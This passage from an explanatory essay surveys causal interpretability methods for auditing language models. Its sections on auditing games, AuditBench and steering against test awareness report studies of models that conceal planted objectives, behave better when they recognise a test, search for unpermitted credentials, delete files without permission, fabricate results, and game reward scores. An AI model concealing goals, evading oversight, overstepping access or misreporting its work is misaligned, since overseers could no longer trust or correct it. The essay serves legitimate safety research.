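When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simpler one. Ayonrinde and Jaburi list other virtues, including whether an explanation predicts results it wasn't designed for and whether it is hard to adjust when results go against it. They consider proofs of accuracy promising because these take several virtues into account. (Jaburi also worked on the proofs for group multiplication.) By these criteria, the five-point account is clearly better than its predecessors. In the XOR networks, though, choosing the smallest circuit still left several candidates, and there is little reason to think a circuit is wrong because it has one more neuron than another.

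### Stating the assumptions

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, want researchers to follow economists, who normally state the assumptions under which their data support a causal conclusion. They propose that a paper should:

1. say in its abstract whether it makes a causal claim
2. name the strategy that supports the claim
3. list the assumptions, with the evidence for each
4. test each core assumption, or say what result would count against it
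5. explain how the conclusions would change if an assumption were false

For the indirect-object circuit, the assumptions would include that the circuit contains all the pathways involved, that patching doesn't activate pathways the model normally leaves unused, and that the logit difference measures the behavior of interest.

Lin and Liu looked at ten well-known interpretability papers, and none had a section on such assumptions. Five of them treated a score, such as faithfulness, as support for a causal claim without separating the score from the assumptions needed to interpret it. In a larger set of 30 papers, they counted 19 to 26 such cases, depending on how they settled disagreements between the two people who classified the papers.

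The larger count is weak evidence. The classifiers had only abstracts and basic details, so they could not detect whether a paper discussed its assumptions later on. A paper can also test an assumption without listing it as one. Wang and colleagues, for example, never listed completeness as an assumption, but they searched for sets of heads that would violate it and reported finding some.

The proposal is still worth adopting, because it takes little effort and shows other researchers which assumptions to challenge. Lin and Liu acknowledge that it could turn into boilerplate, and they want reviewers to look for assumptions that a specific result could refute. For an alignment map, a paper could state that the map should work on names it wasn't trained on and fail on a network with random weights, two conditions that Sutter's maps would not have met.

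## Can intervention tests help audit AI systems and train AI to explain them?

Developers already use intervention tests to assess models before release, even though rival explanations may pass the same tests. Auditors usually begin without a hypothesis. They only suspect that the model may behave badly in some situation, and its training may have taught it not to reveal this.

### A model with a planted objective

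In 2025 Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden objective, which was to please the reward models that score its answers, and asked four teams to discover it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the training. The model first read documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes. Further training taught it to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal that it was doing so. Its odd recipes were therefore only a symptom of the hidden objective.

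Three of the four teams found the objective. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, success depended crucially on access to the training data. Marks's team also tested two ways of getting the model to reveal the objective by having it write text other than the assistant's replies. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model revealed something about the biases in 1.2% of samples when it wrote the user's next message, and in 11.4% when it continued a third-person description of "the assistant".

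The researchers had planted the answer, so nobody needed an intervention to confirm it. Auditors of an ordinary model have no known answer to check against, so they would need another way to test a plausible explanation of its objective.

In the replication, which used Llama-3.3-70B, both sampling techniques failed almost completely after the researchers trained the model not to confess. But they found a sparse autoencoder feature that was active wherever the model acted on a bias, for example when it added needless decimal places or recommended a movie. The feature was also active on the training documents that described the biases. It is a good candidate for a shared cause of the biased behaviors, but the evidence is only correlational, and in the original model the same feature responded mainly to chemistry and technology. Researchers could test whether the feature is a cause by switching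 it off and counting how often the model still recommends movies.

### Editing a description of an activation

Fraser-Taliente's team built a tool that makes hypotheses easier to find. It consists of two language models. One turns an activation into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. If h is the original activation and ĥ the rebuilt one, the first model's reward is

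−‖h − ĥ‖²

so training favors descriptions that contain whatever the second model needs.

An AI agent with this tool could identify the planted objective without access to the training data, which agents with earlier tools could not do reliably. Sparse autoencoders gave no reliable improvement. The tool didn't significantly increase the number of quirks the agents found, but it helped them connect the quirks to their cause. The describing model started as a copy of the audited model, so it had inherited some knowledge of the invented study. A mention of the study could come from that knowledge instead of from the activation. This may not matter to an auditor, but it makes the description weaker evidence about what the audited model was computing at that moment.

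Researchers can also intervene by editing a description, converting the old and new versions into activations, and adding the difference to the model's residual stream. When Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the description mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse and made related changes, such as replacing carrots with cheese. With strong enough steering, the model stopped ending the poem with "rabbit" and usually chose "mouse" or "house", although steering worked only about half the time. This is a fairly weak test of whether the model had planned its rhyme, because the edit might promote the word "mouse" in any context.

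A second experiment avoids that problem. The user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt indicated that even numbers earned a reward. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of a single token and steered with the difference. The model then gave odd numbers more often than when they steered with a random vector, and it always answered with a number. Since the word "penalty" doesn't favor odd numbers by itself, the description probably captured something the model was using to decide.

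Changing the prompt is sometimes enough to test a causal hypothesis. An early version of Opus 4.6 answered one English prompt in Russian. The prompt mentioned vodka, but the descriptions had referred to Russian before that word appeared. When the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still answered in Russian. They suspected that some training examples paired a translated prompt with an untranslated answer, and then found such examples. Retraining without them would test whether they caused the behavior.

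### Do these tools help an auditor?

Testing tools on one planted objective can't show which tools work in general. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and submitted ten guesses in each run. A run succeeded if any guess matched the planted behavior.

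| Tool added to ordinary conversation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Raw text for the model to continue, written by a second AI | 58.0% |
| Generating the user's next message, with a second AI's prompts | 53.2% |
| Opening words forced on the model, written by a second AI | 51.6% |
| Steering toward honesty | 22.3% |

The best tools changed only what the agent put into the model and how it sampled the output. Tools that read or changed activations raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behavior from documents and had the weaker training against confession. They often lowered success when the training against confession was stronger.

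A tool could also turn up useful evidence without helping the agent. Sheshadri and colleagues found that agents sometimes used a tool too little, failed to separate its useful output from noise, or didn't turn the evidence into a hypothesis. The poor result for honesty steering therefore reflects how agents searched with it, and doesn't show how well steering would test a hypothesis that an auditor already has.

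### Does recognizing a test make a model behave better?

Developers do have a specific hypothesis about their own safety tests, which is that a model may behave well partly because it recognizes the test. OpenAI acknowledges that such awareness has already influenced alignment evaluation results. To measure the effect, researchers compute a direction from matched prompts that do and don't mention testing, steer the model against it, and rerun the safety test.

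According to *Balancing rigor and utility*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, suppressing awareness of being tested in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised its rate of misaligned behavior from 0% to 8%. In *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025), steering Qwen3 toward unawareness doubled the rate at which it carried out harmful tasks, but the effects differed between models.

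Anthropic described a more detailed experiment in the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on how it tested the model. Anthropic steered an early version of the model with three directions, for recognizing a test, being monitored, and behaving differently when observed. As controls, it used directions from pairs of sentences on unrelated topics, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it. The steering strength was a tenth of the typical activation size, roughly the highest that didn't cause strange outputs.

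Steering against each of the three directions reduced the model's remarks about being tested and moderately increased misaligned behavior. Cooperation with harmful requests increased the most. Average deception scores rose slightly, but no transcript scored above 4 out of 10. Even with steering, the model misbehaved less than Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did without it. The control directions had smaller or nonsignificant effects.

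These controls make it unlikely that just any disturbance of this size would have had the same effect. But the direction for being monitored might also represent general caution, and a less cautious model would help more with misuse whether or not it had recognized a test. Anthropic could check this by applying the same steering to ordinary work, where it had found signs of test recognition in only seven of about 2,700 turns. If misbehavior rose as much there, test recognition would be a poor explanation for the increase.

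Testing the method where the right answer is known also helps. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, Hua et al. (2026) trained a model to add type hints (labels in Python code) more often during evaluations than in deployment. Steering made it behave during evaluations as it did in deployment. They extracted the steering direction from the model before this training, so the direction could not simply have encoded the new habit. This is a good positive control, although adding type hints is a much simpler behavior than cooperating with misuse.

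### Steering in both directions

Another experiment in the Mythos Preview card shows why one steering test may not be enough. In one transcript, the model searched a computer's memory for login credentials it had no permission to use, while a feature for "unsafe and risky code" was active. Steering against the feature reduced the searching, which on its own would suggest that the feature causes it. But steering toward the feature also reduced the searching, which would suggest the opposite.

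The reason for the conflict was clear from the transcripts. When the feature was suppressed, the model did the task by ordinary means and didn't consider the search. When it was amplified, the model often flagged the task as unsafe and refused to go on. In other settings, moderate amplification made a bad action more common, but stronger amplification made it rarer. Anthropic suspects that the feature represents both the action and the fact that it is objectionable. A researcher who tried only one strength, or only counted searches, would have missed this.

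The same card reports that steering toward directions for feeling peaceful or relaxed made the model deliberate less and take more destructive actions, such as deleting files without permission. Steering toward directions for frustration and paranoia had the opposite effects. Anthropic then looked at transcripts without steering and found the same pattern just before destructive actions.

Reading activations is easier than intervening on them, and some audits rely on reading them. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, an AI investigator used the description tool on transcripts that monitoring had flagged. In one, the model reported simulation results, and the tool's output at those words described the results as fabricated. The transcript confirms that the model never ran the simulation. Steering could help to answer the causal question of whether the model's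 internal recognition of the fabrication affected what it wrote.

### Turning test results into training data

Because an intervention has a definite result, researchers can also use it to train a model. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, did this with activation patching:

1. They patched Qwen3-8B's activation at one token, averaged over a quarter of the layers, from a sentence such as "Rome is the capital of" into "Paris is the capital of". They recorded whether the model's top answer changed, and to what.
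2. They gave a second copy of the model the Paris sentence, the patched-in activation and its location, and asked what the patch would do.
3. They adjusted this second copy, the explainer, to make the recorded result a more likely answer.

They did the same with changes to the input. The model received multiple-choice questions ending in a hint, such as "Hint: B", and the explainer had to predict how removing the hint would affect the answer. The table shows how often each explainer got the whole result right, including both whether the answer changed and what it became:

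| Explainer of Qwen3-8B | Patching an activation | Removing a hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |

Training clearly made a large difference. Li and colleagues attribute Qwen's lead over Llama to "privileged access", meaning that a model can learn to explain its own internals better than another model can. They may be right, but there are less interesting explanations. Qwen can read a Qwen activation in its native format, while Llama has to learn to translate it. On the hint questions, Qwen may predict its own answers well because it works through a question the same way each time.

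Another of their experiments supports the point about format. They trained models to describe what directions in Llama-3.1-8B respond to, and an AI judge scored the descriptions out of 100. Llama-3.1-8B itself scored 76.2, while the much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored 63.9. When the researchers first trained the larger model's translation layer to align the two models' activations, its score rose to 74.1, closing most of the gap.

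Even 64% is far too low for an explainer to replace the intervention, which takes only another run. The explainer would be more useful for suggesting which of many interventions to try. Li and colleagues say that such explanations need to be validated by more rigorous methods when the stakes are high.

### Agents that choose their own experiments

In that training, the researchers chose every intervention, but a scientist also has to decide what to test. *Can an LLM agent discover a causal law*, by Yang, Song and colleagues, describes CausaLab, which places an AI agent in an invented world of "quantum crystals" whose properties affect one another in unknown ways. The agent sees some earlier measurements, can shift one property at a time, and writes down its current hypothesis at every step. It then has to predict the frequency of a new crystal that follows the same law.

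When GPT-5.2 could only observe, it got 92% of these predictions right in worlds with six variables, but its causal graphs had an F1 score of 0.47. F1 combines the share of proposed arrows that are correct with the share of true arrows that the agent proposed. An agent that proposed the right number of arrows and got 47% of them right would have the same score.

This is possible because predicting a crystal's frequency doesn't require knowing which properties cause it. Suppose temperature affects conductivity, and conductivity affects frequency. An agent that thinks temperature affects frequency directly may still predict a new crystal's frequency well, because temperature and conductivity vary together. But it would be wrong about what happens if somebody changes only the conductivity.

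Agents that could intervene as well as observe produced better graphs, with similar or better accuracy. In four-variable worlds, giving agents an expert's sequence of interventions raised accuracy from 48% to 90% but lowered the F1 score. Yang's team concludes that agents learn the structure by choosing experiments themselves. However, the expert's experiments may have been better suited to predicting frequency than to finding arrows. A fairer comparison would give one agent the exact experiments that another had chosen, so that only the act of choosing differed.

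The agents also tended to stop early, leaving about half of their permitted interventions unused. In successful runs, the final hypothesis matched 90.8% of the data the agent had collected, compared with 45.6% in failed runs. That gap might only mean that some worlds were easier. In a more direct test, the researchers added a step requiring the agent to check its hypothesis against its own data, and accuracy in four-variable worlds rose from 48% to 60%.

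Training can improve the choice of experiments too. In *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)*, Cooper and Velasquez (2026) give a small language model the causal graph and have it choose interventions that will help a second program, the learner, estimate the equations relating the graph's variables. At each step, the model suggests four interventions. ACE tries each on a copy of the learner and measures how much the copy's error falls. It then carries out the best one and trains the model to prefer it to the worst.

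ACE learns from comparisons between candidate experiments because each experiment tends to reduce error less as the learner improves. The typical reduction fell about 500-fold over training, so the same score could be poor early on and excellent later. The ranking of candidates stayed much more stable. On a five-variable problem, ACE's median error was 0.61, compared with a median of 1.99 for a method that chose experiments by their expected information. A standard reinforcement-learning method that used the scores themselves ended with an error of 2.08. With 30 variables, ACE's error was 1.95, and choosing at random gave 5.80.

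These results are averages or medians over only three to five runs, and ACE's results varied a lot. ACE also runs all four candidates in the environment before choosing one. This takes little effort in a simulator, but a laboratory would have to do four experiments to select one.

### What happens when passing the test is the goal?

The Marks model had learned to exploit the known biases of its graders, which shows what can go wrong when training rewards a flawed score. A model that proposes causal hypotheses and is rewarded whenever an intervention supports them could similarly learn to make vague claims, choose interventions with predictable results, or rely on artifacts of the test.

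Written descriptions of activations are already more accurate when they are vague. Fraser-Taliente's team checked them against the text the model had been reading and found that claims about general themes were true more often than claims about details. For a passage on Korean historical records, one description named a specific chronicle that the passage never mentioned. The descriptions became more informative during training, but the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat. Deleting a true claim usually hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, so the reward discouraged false claims, but only weakly.

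In some early runs, the pressure also turned the descriptions into garbled text while the reconstruction score kept rising. The researchers prevented this by first training both models on ordinary summaries. They also checked for a hidden code by paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering their points and translating them into French. The scores fell only slightly, which suggests that most of the information was in the meaning. Still, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues expect that enough optimization would produce such a code.

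The untrained Qwen model shows how a test with too many easy cases could mislead. It usually predicted that removing a hint would change nothing. Its predicted answer was right in 96.4% of the cases where the answer really stayed the same, and in 10.3% of the others. On a test where 90% of answers stay the same, it would score

0.9 × 96.4% + 0.1 × 10.3% ≈ 88%

with almost no ability to tell when a hint matters. Li and colleagues guarded against this in their patching data by including equal numbers of changed and unchanged answers at each token position and group of layers. An explainer therefore couldn't do well just by learning that patches in certain places rarely matter. A model that picks its own interventions could undo this balance by picking the easy ones. ACE's reward includes a bonus for trying neglected variables and values, and Cooper and Velasquez found that the bonus was essential.

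As for artifacts, optimization can certainly find them, as distributed alignment search did in the MLP with random weights.

### Making the test harder to game

One defense is to score a claim by how much it improves on a baseline prediction:

score = log₂ [P(result given the claim) / P(result given the baseline)]

Suppose the baseline gives a 10% chance that a patch will change the answer to "Italy", and the claim implies an 80% chance. If the answer does become "Italy", the score is log₂ (0.8/0.1) = 3. If it doesn't, the score is log₂ (0.2/0.9), or about −2.2. A claim too vague to change the prediction scores zero either way. The baseline has to include everything that is easy to predict, such as which layers rarely matter, or the proposer will earn credit for obvious claims.

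Researchers can also reserve some interventions for the final test, and these should be of a different kind from the ones used in training. CausaLab's new crystal had unfamiliar property values, but agents with the wrong graph could still predict its frequency. Asking what would happen if somebody shifted the crystal's conductivity would have identified more of these agents. For claims about neural networks, researchers could train a proposer on patching results and test it with ablations, new sentence patterns and a network with random weights.

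A third option is to make proposers compete. Suppose one proposes that temperature affects frequency through conductivity, and the other proposes that temperature affects both directly. Shifting the temperature changes the frequency under either hypothesis, so a proposer could pass that test with the wrong one. If a rival proposer may choose the intervention, it will shift the conductivity, which changes the frequency only under the first hypothesis. This works only if someone proposes the right rival hypothesis. If both proposers come from the same model, they may overlook the same possibilities, so it makes sense to include some interventions that neither chose.
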